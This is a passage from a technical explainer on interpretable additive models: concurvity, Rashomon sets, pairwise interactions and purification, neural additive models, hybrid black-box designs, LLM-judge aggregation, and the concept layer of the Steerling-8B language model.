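The correlation is between two curves' contributions across the training data, and λ sets the penalty's strength. They tested the penalty on neural additive models, which are GAMs whose curves are small neural networks.

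In a test on California house prices, 60 models were trained with the penalty and 60 without it. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely canceled each other out. With it, both features made only small contributions, and the importance of most features varied less between runs. The curve for median income, which had little overlap with other features, hardly changed. The penalty raised the average prediction error by about 10 percent, from 0.58 to 0.64.

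The penalty makes the curves easier to read, but it cannot supply information missing from the data. When Siems and colleagues gave a model two identical features, the penalty made it select one of them arbitrarily. For longitude and latitude in the housing data, the importance scores fell into two clusters, which suggests that different runs relied on different features.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar criticism using artificial data with seven features, of which only the first, fifth and sixth directly affected the outcome. They had generated the fifth feature from the third, and when they replaced the fifth with the third in the model, the error rose by just 2 percent. A user who saw only the second model would credit the wrong feature. They also built an example in which the penalty reduced the correlation between two curves but left a nonlinear dependence, so the separate contributions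 were still hard to interpret.

### Confidence bands and sets of good models

A confidence band around a curve shows how much the curve might change if someone collected new data and retrained the model. In tests by Fang and colleagues, resampling gave unreliable intervals for the EBM. For their tree-averaging variant, they proved how the errors in each curve behave as the dataset grows, so they can compute a band without retraining. In the test with five features, their intervals for predictions were 2.61 wide on average, compared with 0.39 for resampling. Their intervals were wider partly because their model was less accurate, but the resampling intervals were also much too narrow.

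The proof assumes that the true relationship is additive, that it has no sudden jumps, and that no single value accounts for a large share of the data. The P/F ratio violates the last two assumptions. The fastest version of the method also assumes that the features' effects do not overlap, while a slower version only requires them to be sufficiently distinct. Even a correct band shows only how one algorithm's curve varies with the sample. It does not measure the disagreement between an EBM and a spline model or reveal artifacts in how people recorded the data. If a hospital collected more records and filled in the missing ratios the same way, the band around the false drop would narrow.

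Another approach is to show people many good models instead of one. Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to noise in the world. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the data cannot rule out many of the competing models.

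*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to search this set. A GAM with fixed bins can be written as a list of numbers, and all the lists whose loss stays below a chosen limit, such as 1 percent above the minimum, form a single region without holes or dents. The method fits an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, inside this region. A computer can then quickly draw thousands of good models from the ellipsoid or find the highest and lowest importance a feature has among the models in it.

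This method can identify conclusions that do not depend on which good model someone happens to train. In a dataset of 768 women, glucose was the most important predictor of diabetes throughout the set of good models. Other patterns were less certain. In the intensive-care data, Zhong and colleagues noticed a sharp dip in the P/F curve near 330 and drew 10,000 models to check how common it was. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, but in some of the others the curve jumped up at the same place. Only 0.012 percent of the patients, or about three people, fell in that bin, so a model could move the curve a long way there with almost no effect on its loss. That is too few people to be the large group with filled-in ratios that Chen and colleagues describe, so this dip probably has a different cause even though it is in nearly the same place.

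Zhang and colleagues consider a set of models the best available compromise, because experts can choose among them using knowledge that isn't in the data. But all the models in a set can share the same mistake. For example, if 60 percent of patients have the same filled-in value, any model that predicts their risk badly will be too inaccurate to be included in the set. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that people may struggle to make sense of so many possible models.

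Reporting overlapping features together can help. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) extends the EBM's importance score from single features to groups. In the temperature example, the three models have different curves for temperature and distance, but in all three the two features together add 0.4 per degree.

### Accurate about the model, wrong about the data

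The graphs of all three temperature models describe the models' calculations exactly, so they have perfect fidelity to the models. Chang and colleagues use a separate term, data fidelity, for how well a model's curves capture the real patterns in the data. A GAM's graphs guarantee only fidelity to the model.

If a bank uses an additive model to score applicants, an auditor can read exactly how it calculated a score, and for this purpose it does not matter that other models would have been equally accurate. A flat curve for race means that the model does not use race directly, but other features may stand in for it. Someone who wants to know whether race is related to repayment needs more than this one graph.

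Models that give features different weights may still make similar predictions about the same people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built simple point-scoring models that were similarly accurate but had different weights. The models' predictions agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case. When the predictions differ, Singh and Castillo suggest giving the inmate the lowest predicted risk.

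The ambiguity is more serious when an additive model is a post-hoc explanation of a black box. Two additive models can approximate a neural network's scores equally well but attribute them to different features. An auditor who compares them with the network only on real cases cannot tell which is right. The auditor can also test the network on invented cases that break the usual relationship between the features. For a patient with a temperature of 39 degrees and a recorded distance of 0, Model A adds nothing to the log-odds, Model B adds 0.4 and Model C adds 1.2, so the network's output could show which model describes it best. However, the training data contained no such patient, and the network may score impossible patients differently from real ones.

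## Adding interactions and neural networks to an additive model

No set of separate curves can reproduce the bank that takes eight points off applicants who have both a low income and high debts. The model needs a term for the two features together. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added such terms to a GAM and called the result a GA2M:

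g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum runs over the features and the second over selected pairs of features. Each fᵢⱼ is a table with one value for each combination of the two features' bins. A heat map can show this table, with one feature along each axis and colors for the contributions.

With p features, there are p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 50 features give 1,225 pairs. That is too many heat maps to read, and most pairs have little or no interaction, so the designer has to choose which pairs to include.

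### Choosing the pairs

Lou and colleagues developed a method called FAST that ranks all the pairs without fitting a full table for each one:

1. Fit the single-feature curves and compute the error that remains for each person.
2. Take a pair of features and cut each one's range in two, which divides people into four groups.
3. Predict the average remaining error in each group, and measure how much error is left after that.
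4. Try every combination of cuts, and score the pair by the best result.

In the loan example, the remaining errors are −2 for applicants with neither problem, +2 for those with only one, and −2 for those with both. Subtracting the average error for each of the four combinations removes these errors completely, so the pair would get a perfect score. After ranking the pairs, the program freezes the single-feature curves and fits full tables for the top pairs to the remaining errors.

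In a test with 10,000 artificial cases and 10 features, FAST ranked ten of the eleven truly interacting pairs at the top of its list. It took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves. A method that found all eleven took almost a week. With 100 features and 4,950 pairs, however, FAST needed about a million cases to produce a fairly reliable ranking. Correlated features can also cause errors. If one feature nearly duplicates another, FAST may select the duplicate as half of an interacting pair.

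On ten real datasets, adding pairwise interactions to a GAM reduced its error by an average of 16 percent when predicting quantities and 19 percent when predicting categories, close to the 17 and 21 percent that random forests achieved. The benefit varied widely. The error rate fell from 17.8 to 8.6 percent for letter recognition, but only from 28.8 to 28.2 percent on a physics dataset.

These models were harder to read than you would expect from the formula, because on five of the datasets they had 1,000 pair terms. Lou and colleagues recommend ranking the terms by the size of their contributions so that a reader can start with the most important. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which has ten of 1,035 possible pairs, is a better example of a GA2M that someone could read in full.

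### Effects hidden in a pair table

A model with both curves and pair tables can store the same effect in more than one place. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of dying for patients who have both a fever and low blood oxygen, and adds nothing for anyone else. The model could keep the whole effect in the pair table, with a 1 in one cell and zeros in the others. Its fever curve would then be flat, and a reader who looked only at that curve would conclude that fever doesn't matter.

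If the four combinations are equally common, the same function can also be split like this:

| Fever | Low oxygen | Product | Average | Fever effect | Oxygen effect | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The product averages 0.25 over all patients and 0.5 among those with a fever, so the fever effect is +0.25 for them and −0.25 for everyone else. The oxygen effect is calculated the same way. The pure interaction is what remains after subtracting the average and the two effects from the product. The last four columns add up to the product in every row, so the predictions are the same as before, but the fever curve now has a step of 0.5. The bank's penalty is this product function multiplied by −8, and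 its best additive description was the average plus the two single-feature effects.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that a model which adds 1 for patients with a fever *or* low oxygen has the same single-feature effects as one which adds 1 only for patients with both. The two original heat maps look like different kinds of interaction, but they differ only in the signs of the pure interaction and in the average, which is 0.75 for the "or" model and 0.25 for the "and" model. The direction of an effect can also be ambiguous. In an example from *SCAN* (2026), x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2), so the separate x₁ term rises in one version and falls in the other.

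Functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance, is a rule for choosing one version. It writes a function as an average, plus single-feature effects, plus pair effects, and so on, and moves as much as possible into the simpler terms. For a pair table, this means that every row and every column must have a weighted average of zero:

Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 0 for every value of xᵢ, and the same with i and j exchanged

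The sum runs over the values of xⱼ, and the weight w is the share of people with each combination of values.

Lengerich and colleagues wrote a program that converts a finished model into this form, a process they call purification. The program subtracts each row's average from the pair table and adds it to the first feature's curve, then does the same with the columns and the second feature's curve. It repeats these steps until all the row and column averages are zero, then moves the average of each curve into the intercept. The model's predictions stay the same.

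The result depends on the weights. If fever and low oxygen occur independently, the step in the fever curve equals the share of patients with low oxygen, since fever raises the risk only for them. The step is 0.1 in a clinic where a tenth of patients have low oxygen and 0.9 in an intensive-care unit where nine tenths do, even though both use the same model. A purified curve is therefore an average over a particular population, and an auditor who presents one should name that population. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the training data, a natural choice if the people the model will score resemble those in the data.

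Purification can correct serious misreadings. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the original heat map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues traced this to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification removed the problem. GA2Ms need less correction because they fit the curves before the pairs. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve, but it considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test that was part of many interactions. The new shape of that curve depended on the weights.

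Purification doesn't resolve concurvity, because it moves effects from pair tables to curves but not from one curve to another. The three temperature models in the previous section have no pair tables, so purification would leave their contradictory curves unchanged. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) suggests training with one penalty against interactions and another against overlapping curves, but does not test the combination.

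Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the outcome. If fever doubles a patient's risk and low oxygen triples it, a patient with both has six times the risk, which is more than the sum of the two separate increases. On a logarithmic scale the contributions add, because log(2 × 3) = log 2 + log 3. So a model may need a pair table to predict a quantity but not its logarithm.

### Curves computed by neural networks

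Designers can also change how a model computes each curve. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neural additive model (NAM), in which every feature has its own small neural network. A typical one has three hidden layers and 6,401 parameters. Each network is a black box, but it takes only one number as input, such as age, so anyone can run it on the full range of values and plot the results. This would not work for a network that takes many features at once.

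The networks have their own inductive bias. Agarwal and colleagues found that standard networks learned smooth curves and failed to fit a deliberately jagged dataset. They designed a new unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of w, so a small change in w can make the curve much steeper. On intensive-care data, NAMs with these units learned jumpier curves than NAMs with standard units, but were about as accurate.

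NAMs and EBMs performed similarly on four datasets. For California house prices, the typical error was 0.562 for the NAM, 0.557 for the EBM and 0.492 for an unrestricted neural network. A NAM's main advantage is that it can be trained as part of a larger network. For example, Agarwal and colleagues used one to estimate how the benefits of Covid-19 treatments varied with patients' characteristics.

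Separate networks can be unstable and expensive. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, instead used a single network to compute 100 basic curves, and built every feature's curve as a weighted sum of them:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀(xᵢ)

All features share the functions h, and only the weights a differ. On a dataset of bird photographs with 278 features, this reduced the number of parameters from 2.3 million to 0.5 million. Radenovic and colleagues trained both kinds of model 100 times on the California data with different random starting points. The curves had an average standard deviation of 0.99 for the NAMs and 0.20 for the neural basis models. The NAM curves varied most where there were few data. The more stable curves are not necessarily more accurate, since sharing the functions h could lead every run to the same mistake.

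Both designs can include pairs, with networks that take two inputs. A test on predicting the type of forest from 54 features shows what each extension adds:

| Model | Correct predictions | Possible terms of the highest order |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 73.7% | 54 |
| With pairs | 89.1% | 1,431 |
| With triples | 96.3% | 24,804 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 96.9% | – |

Adding triples made the model perform nearly as well as the black box, but Radenovic and colleagues do not consider that version interpretable because triples are hard to visualize. The version with pairs is not much easier to read, since it uses all 1,431 pairs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) proposes a layer that learns which features to keep, mainly because training a two-input network for every pair takes too much computing power.

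### When an explanation is hard to compute

A person can see every curve in a model and still be unable to answer some questions about its decisions. Suppose an applicant scores 5 points above the bank's cutoff and wants to know which facts about her were enough to secure the loan, whatever the others had been. Such a set of facts is called a sufficient explanation, and the smallest one is usually the most informative.

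In an additive model, we can find the smallest set of features that guarantees an applicant's loan by first calculating how much a change in each feature could lower her score. Suppose her score is 5 points above the approval threshold, and the largest possible drops are 4 points for income, 3 for debts, 1 for late payments and 0.5 for the age of her account. Together they could lower her score by 8.5 points, which is more than her margin of 5. We then hold the feature with the largest possible drop, income, at its actual value. The others can now lower her score by at most 4.5 points, so her income alone guarantees the loan. If the remaining total were still above 5, we would also fix the feature with the next largest drop, and so on.

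This method works because adding up the worst case for each component gives the worst case for the sum. It only requires finding the lowest point of each curve within the allowed range, but that can be hard. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyzes how the difficulty depends on the components. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can guarantee this, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P does not equal NP.

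| Type of curve | Values a feature can take | Smallest sufficient explanation | Smallest set of changes that flips the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | A short fixed list | Easy | Easy |
| Splines | A wide or continuous range | Easy | Easy |
| Neural networks or boosted trees | A wide or continuous range | Hard | Hard |

A computer can check every entry in a short list and use a formula to find the lowest point of a spline, but a neural network may have a narrow dip almost anywhere. The result for boosted trees matters less for EBMs in practice, because a finished EBM is stored as lookup tables and so belongs in the first row.

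Some questions are hard to answer even when the model's curves are lookup tables. One is whether a feature can ever change a yes-or-no decision. Even if the feature's curve isn't flat, the other features may never bring the score close enough to the cutoff. Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among the features, are also hard to compute for a yes-or-no decision. For a predicted quantity, they are easy to compute from lookup tables or splines, because each feature's share comes directly from its own curve.

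The difficulty of finding a network's lowest point also affects how people read NAMs. Agarwal and colleagues call the plotted curves an exact description of how a NAM computes its predictions. The underlying functions are exact, but a plot shows only sampled points. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sufficient explanations by evaluating each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points. They then checked the results with a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. It confirmed only 31 percent of the explanations on one financial dataset and 25 percent on another. The plots may still have looked right, because the smallest explanation often leaves so little margin that even a slight error in a curve's lowest point can invalidate it. Using the verifier during the search guaranteed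 that the explanations were sufficient, but on the second dataset each one took about five minutes instead of seven seconds.

With interactions, we can no longer rely on adding up each term's worst case to find the model's worst case. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two pair terms share a feature. When that feature is 0, the terms contribute −2 and +3, and when it is 1, they contribute +3 and −2. The total is always 1, but adding the two worst cases gives −4. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient explanation can be as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if the number of features per term is capped at some fixed limit. The theorem does not show that this limit can be as low as two, so it leaves the exact difficulty for GA2Ms open.

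One way around the problem is to allow interactions only within small, separate groups of features. The program can then treat each group as a single term and add up the groups' worst cases. On nine datasets, this restriction lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with using every pair. On home-equity loan data, the smallest explanations contained 21 percent of the features on average, compared with 55 percent for a simpler search that removes features one at a time. A designer who expects to need such guarantees therefore has a good reason to limit which features can interact, not just the number of pairs.

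### Separate curves for separate situations

Another way to keep a model readable is to replace heat maps with more curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which can give a feature several curves and use simple conditions to choose between them. In a CALM that predicts bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A GA2M trained on the same data spreads the hour's effect over one curve and seven heat maps.

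To find the conditions, the training program fits a black-box model, XGBoost by default. For each feature whose effect varies a lot in that model, it grows a small decision tree that splits the data into groups where the effect is more uniform. It keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the black box, then fits the final curves to the real outcomes. The black box is not part of the finished model, but a CALM cannot include an interaction that the black box did not capture.

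The conditions can cause jumps that a feature's own curve doesn't show. In the rental model, temperature and year each have one curve for hours up to 6 a.m. and another for later hours. Moving from 6 to 7 a.m. switches both of those curves, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals on top of the change in the hour's own curve. A dotted line and an arrow on the hour's graph show the jump's location and direction, but a reader can't get its exact size from that graph.

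CALMs with up to four curves per feature were more accurate than a GAM on 11 of 24 datasets and about as accurate on the other 13. They were less accurate than EBMs with pairs on 11 datasets and more accurate on only one. CALMs closed a median of 37 percent of the gap between a GAM and XGBoost when predicting quantities and 31 percent when predicting categories. They added about eight curves to the GAM, while the EBMs added 14 or 15 heat maps.

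In one study, 25 participants correctly answered only 54 percent of questions about the hour's effect using CALM graphs, and 34 percent using a GA2M's curve and heat maps. All participants saw the two formats in the same order, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference.

A CALM assigns every part of a prediction to a single feature, but that assignment can be arbitrary. In the example of fever and low oxygen, one CALM could use two fever curves, a flat one for patients with normal oxygen and one with a step of 1 for patients with low oxygen. Another could use two oxygen curves that depend on fever. The two models make the same prediction for every patient, and if the four combinations of fever and oxygen level are equally common, centering gives both an intercept of 0.25. But for a patient with both problems, the first model assigns the remaining 0.75 to fever and the second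 assigns it to low oxygen.

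## Additive models with black-box remainders or inputs

The designs in the previous section try to keep every term readable, even when there are hundreds of them. A designer can also give up on part of the model, keeping one curve per feature and letting a black box supply whatever the curves miss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, built a model of this kind:

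f(x) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + κ(x)

The last term, κ, is a set of boosted trees that takes all the features at once and that nobody can read. We can call it the remainder. In one example, a predicted income of $150,000 is the sum of $40,000 for a doctorate, $80,000 for a degree in computer science, $20,000 for working in California and $10,000 from the remainder.

Each training round adjusts the readable part's curves, which are splines, and then adds a small tree fitted to the remaining errors. One penalty removes features from the readable part, and another restrains the trees. The model becomes an ordinary GAM if the penalty on the trees is very strong, or an ordinary black box if the penalty on the curves is.

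The model had a lower error than an EBM with pairs on seven of eight datasets and tied on the eighth. Its error was often close to that of XGBoost. On an energy-use dataset, a GAM left 83 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 45 percent for the partly readable model and 42 percent for XGBoost.

### Scoring the readable part

Wang and colleagues measure how much of such a model is readable with a ratio based on R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains:

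score = R² of the curves alone / R² of the whole model

Suppose a bank uses this kind of model to predict a repayment score. The curves alone explain 0.60 of the variation and the whole model explains 0.75, so the ratio is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. This ratio is an average over all applicants, so any one applicant's prediction may be more or less than 80 percent readable.

If the true repayment scores have a variance of 100, the curves alone leave an average squared error of 40, and the whole model leaves 25. When the remainder is well fitted, the average square of its output equals the difference, 15. The remainder could produce that average by moving every applicant's prediction by about 3.9 points, or by moving the predictions for 15 out of every 100 applicants by 10 points and leaving the rest unchanged.

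For one of those 15 applicants, the curves and intercept add up to 46. The remainder subtracts 10, so her prediction is 36. If the bank requires 40, it refuses her a loan that she would have received based on the curves and intercept alone. Even a tiny remainder can decide the outcome for someone close to the cutoff. An auditor can count how often this happens, without understanding the trees, by comparing the whole model's decisions with those based on the curves and intercept alone.

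Wang and colleagues show a prediction for one patient with Parkinson's disease in which the remainder contributes only 0.011. They give that prediction a score of 0.92, but they define the score for a set of cases, so the size of the remainder is more informative for a single patient.

The ratio also depends on how training happened to divide the prediction between the two parts of the model. The table compares both parts with a GAM that Wang and colleagues trained separately. The R² values follow from the average errors they report over five test splits, so the ratios match only approximately.

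| Dataset | R² of whole model | R² of its readable part | Score | R² of separate GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 0.552 | 0.109 | 0.196 | 0.167 |
| Power grid | 0.955 | 0.782 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| Crime | 0.923 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.909 |

For energy use, the low score reflects a real need for the black box, since the separate GAM also does badly. On the crime data, the model appears from its score of 0.235 to depend mostly on its trees, but a GAM on its own explains about 98 percent as much as the whole model, so the trees had fit patterns that curves could have fit. Wang and colleagues suggest that users who want full transparency could discard the trees and keep the curves, but on the crime data they would do much better to train a new GAM.

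Limiting the number of features has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues allowed at most eight features in the readable part, the error on the power grid data stayed the same, but the score fell from 0.822 to 0.331. Comparisons with EBMs are also difficult, because the study counts an EBM's pair tables as unreadable. A person can at least view each pair as a heat map, which is not possible for the trees.

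### Features that come back through the remainder

The trees receive every feature, so a feature with no curve can still affect the prediction. In a plain GAM, a flat curve for race would rule out direct use of race, but here the trees could still use it. The trees may even contain single-feature effects. Purification could move those effects into the curves, but the training procedure does not include this step.

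Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, avoid this problem by giving each part its own features. Their example is predicting how long patients stay in intensive care after heart surgery. Clinicians choose a few familiar variables for a simple regression, and all the other variables go into an unrestricted function:

predicted stay = regression on the chosen variables + r(combinations of the other variables)

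The model now uses a chosen variable directly only through the regression. However, it cannot represent an interaction between a chosen variable and one that was not chosen. In one simulation where the data had exactly this structure, the model's typical error was 1.7, compared with 5.0 for a GAM and 6.1 for linear regression. When the variables depended strongly on one another, its advantage over the GAM nearly disappeared, with an error of 9.9 against the GAM's 10.4.

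Sani and colleagues also suggest that experts use the unreadable term, r, to decide which patients' cases to investigate. A large r means that the simple regression and the full model disagree about a patient, though it doesn't explain why.

### Sending each case to one model or the other

A hybrid model divides the cases instead of the predictions. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start with a finished black box and train a readable model to replace it on some of the data. In one version, the readable model consists of two lists of rules. A bank's hybrid might work like this:

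1. If the applicant has no late payments and a debt ratio below 0.3, approve the loan.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has more than five late payments, refuse it.
3. Otherwise, use the black box's decision.

Training balances the model's accuracy, the brevity of its rules and the share of cases the rules can decide. Wang and Lin call this share the model's transparency. It is 0 for a pure black box and 1 for a model that uses only rules, and a designer can plot the best accuracy available at each level in between. The training program needs only the black box's predictions, so a company can take part without revealing its model.

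If the hybrid has a transparency of 0.80, 80 out of 100 applicants get a complete explanation and 20 get none. If a partly readable model made of curves and a remainder scores 0.80, all 100 applicants get an explanation that may be incomplete. The hybrid is more useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision, because it is always clear whether a rule decided the case, and if one did, that rule is the actual reason for the decision.

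However, the 20 applicants without an explanation are unlikely to be typical, because the rules are meant for clearly positive or clearly negative cases and leave the borderline ones to the black box. Those are often the decisions people most want to dispute. Wang and Lin suggest using a post-hoc explanation for these cases.

### Readable sums of unreadable judges

In all these designs, the inputs to the readable part are facts such as age or income. An additive model can also be readable when its inputs come from black boxes. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined the grades that ten language models gave to other models' answers. Each of these judges followed written instructions for grading one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. The researchers then trained models to predict an overall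 rating from the ten grades. They used 2,000 answers, a fifth of them for testing.

The overall ratings did not come from people. A language model produced them while playing one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The methods compared as follows:

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
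| GAM | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The gap of 0.003 between the GAM and the neural network is negligible with only about 400 test answers, so keeping the judges' contributions separate barely reduced performance.

The gap between linear regression and the GAM is harder to interpret. Sprejer and colleagues describe their linear models as fitted to the judges' average grade or to the best single judge's grade, not to all ten grades separately. If so, the GAM had two advantages: it could fit curves, and it could use each judge's grade separately. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the curves helped. Comparing the GAM with a linear regression that has a separate weight for each of the ten judges would show this.

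The choice of target made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Replacing the randomly chosen character's rating with the average of all 14 raised the GAM's R² from 0.575 to 0.695. Much of the unexplained variation in the original test probably came from disagreement between the characters.

The GAM's graphs show how much the predicted rating changes when the truthfulness grade rises from 2 to 3, but not why a judge gave a 3. The truthfulness judge is instructed to ignore an answer's tone, but only tests of the judge could show whether it does. A curve can correct for a judge that is always too harsh. In tests that distorted the judges' grading scales, the plain average lost up to 40 percent of its R², while the trained models stayed fairly stable. But if a judge confuses a confident tone with truth, its curve will describe the effect of that confusion.

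The judges' names can also make their grades seem more distinct than they are. The honesty judge grades how well an answer expresses uncertainty, which the truthfulness judge is also instructed to reward. If the two grades overlap, the model may divide their shared effect between them arbitrarily, as in the temperature example. This could partly explain why Sprejer and colleagues found truthfulness among the most important judges and honesty among the least important.

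Their measure of importance is also a problem. They define a judge's importance as one minus the p-value of its curve. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the judge had no effect. A small p-value is therefore evidence of an effect, but the effect may be tiny.

Suppose each extra point from a judge raises the predicted rating by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The p-value is about 0.32, so the importance is 0.68. If the effect stayed at 0.05, four times as much data would halve the standard error and raise the importance to 0.95, and sixteen times as much would raise it above 0.999. A judge with an effect of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.25 would also have an importance of 0.95, although its effect is ten times larger.

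Sprejer and colleagues repeated the analysis 20 times with slightly different settings and got a stable ranking, but the ranking still measures statistical evidence rather than the size of each judge's contribution. They describe the low importance of the harmlessness judge as concerning for safety. A reader could check whether harmlessness matters little to the model by calculating the average size of each judge's contribution from its curve. Even a small average for harmlessness might only mean that few of the 2,000 answers were harmful.

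### Language models with an additive concept layer

Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters built by the company Guide Labs, has both an unreadable remainder and opaque inputs. Like other language models, it gives each word or word fragment in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The final step is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last activation, h.

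Guide Labs inserted a layer just before this step. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the activation into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each concept has a learned direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h, and an activation strength between 0 and 1. A concept's contribution to a word's logit is its strength multiplied by the amount its direction would add to that logit at full strength. For example, if a football concept has a strength of 0.8 and its direction would add 2.5 to the logit of "goal" at full strength, it contributes 2.0. The logit is exactly the sum of these contributions and the residual's.

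Steerling has 33,732 known concepts, which the team defined before training it. A language model first tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 500 million tags, and the team grouped these into named concepts. The team then trained another model to label the full training data with these concepts, and Steerling learned to match the labels. Steerling also has 101,196 unknown concepts, which it learned without labels to represent what the known ones missed. After the main training run, the team limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, so a full account of one word can still have 160 terms plus the residual.

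The residual is what is left of h after subtracting the two groups of concepts, much like the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The three parts therefore add up to h no matter what the concepts are. Replacing every concept's direction with random numbers would change the residual, but the sum would still be exact. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the parts are meaningful. Madsen and colleagues recognize that the residual could carry most of the information in h. To prevent this, they train the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, and they randomly switch off the residual during training.

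An earlier version, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, so only the known and unknown concepts reached the final step. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a smaller model. Without the residual, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, leveled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, so they kept the residual.

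The finished model seems to depend less on the residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing it after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Perhaps the residual matters most while the concepts are still forming, but the two tests used models of different sizes, so they do not establish this.

### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

To measure the concepts' share of a prediction, Madsen and colleagues compare the absolute sizes of the three contributions to a logit:

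concept share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The average was 0.851 after the main training run and 0.876 after a shorter second stage. Since the formula combines the known and unknown concepts, these figures do not show how much of the model's output comes from concepts with names. It also ignores plus and minus signs, so it can hide contributions that cancel out. In this invented example, all three words have nearly the same concept share as Steerling's average:

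| Word | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +3 | +1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| B | +0.5 | +6.5 | +1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| C | +4 | −3 | +1 | 2 | 0.875 |

A reader can attribute half of word A's logit to named concepts, but only a sixteenth of word B's. For word C, the known and unknown concepts mostly cancel each other out, and the residual supplies half of the logit. When two words have close logits, the residual can determine which one the model ranks higher, just as a small remainder can determine whether a loan is approved. An auditor would find it more useful to have separate figures for the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual, and a count of how often removing the residual changes the word the model ranks highest.

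The unknown concepts may still be meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 that the company considers new concepts. Guide Labs argues against post-hoc methods on the grounds that activations can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, but people who name Steerling's unknown concepts also have to interpret unlabeled directions after training.

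### What the known concepts mean

Even a known concept is an opaque input, like a judge's grade, because a reader cannot follow the calculation that determines how active it is. The concept layer contains about 4 percent of the model's parameters, and nearly all the rest belong to the ordinary neural network that does this calculation. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

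A concept's strength may also carry information that its name doesn't indicate, a problem called concept leakage. In the team's example, a concept named "sports" also encodes a person's gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" to a word would still be correct, but a reader would not know that it included gender. To reduce leakage, the team often replaced the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels during the main training run. They phased this out in the second stage because no labels are available when people use the model.

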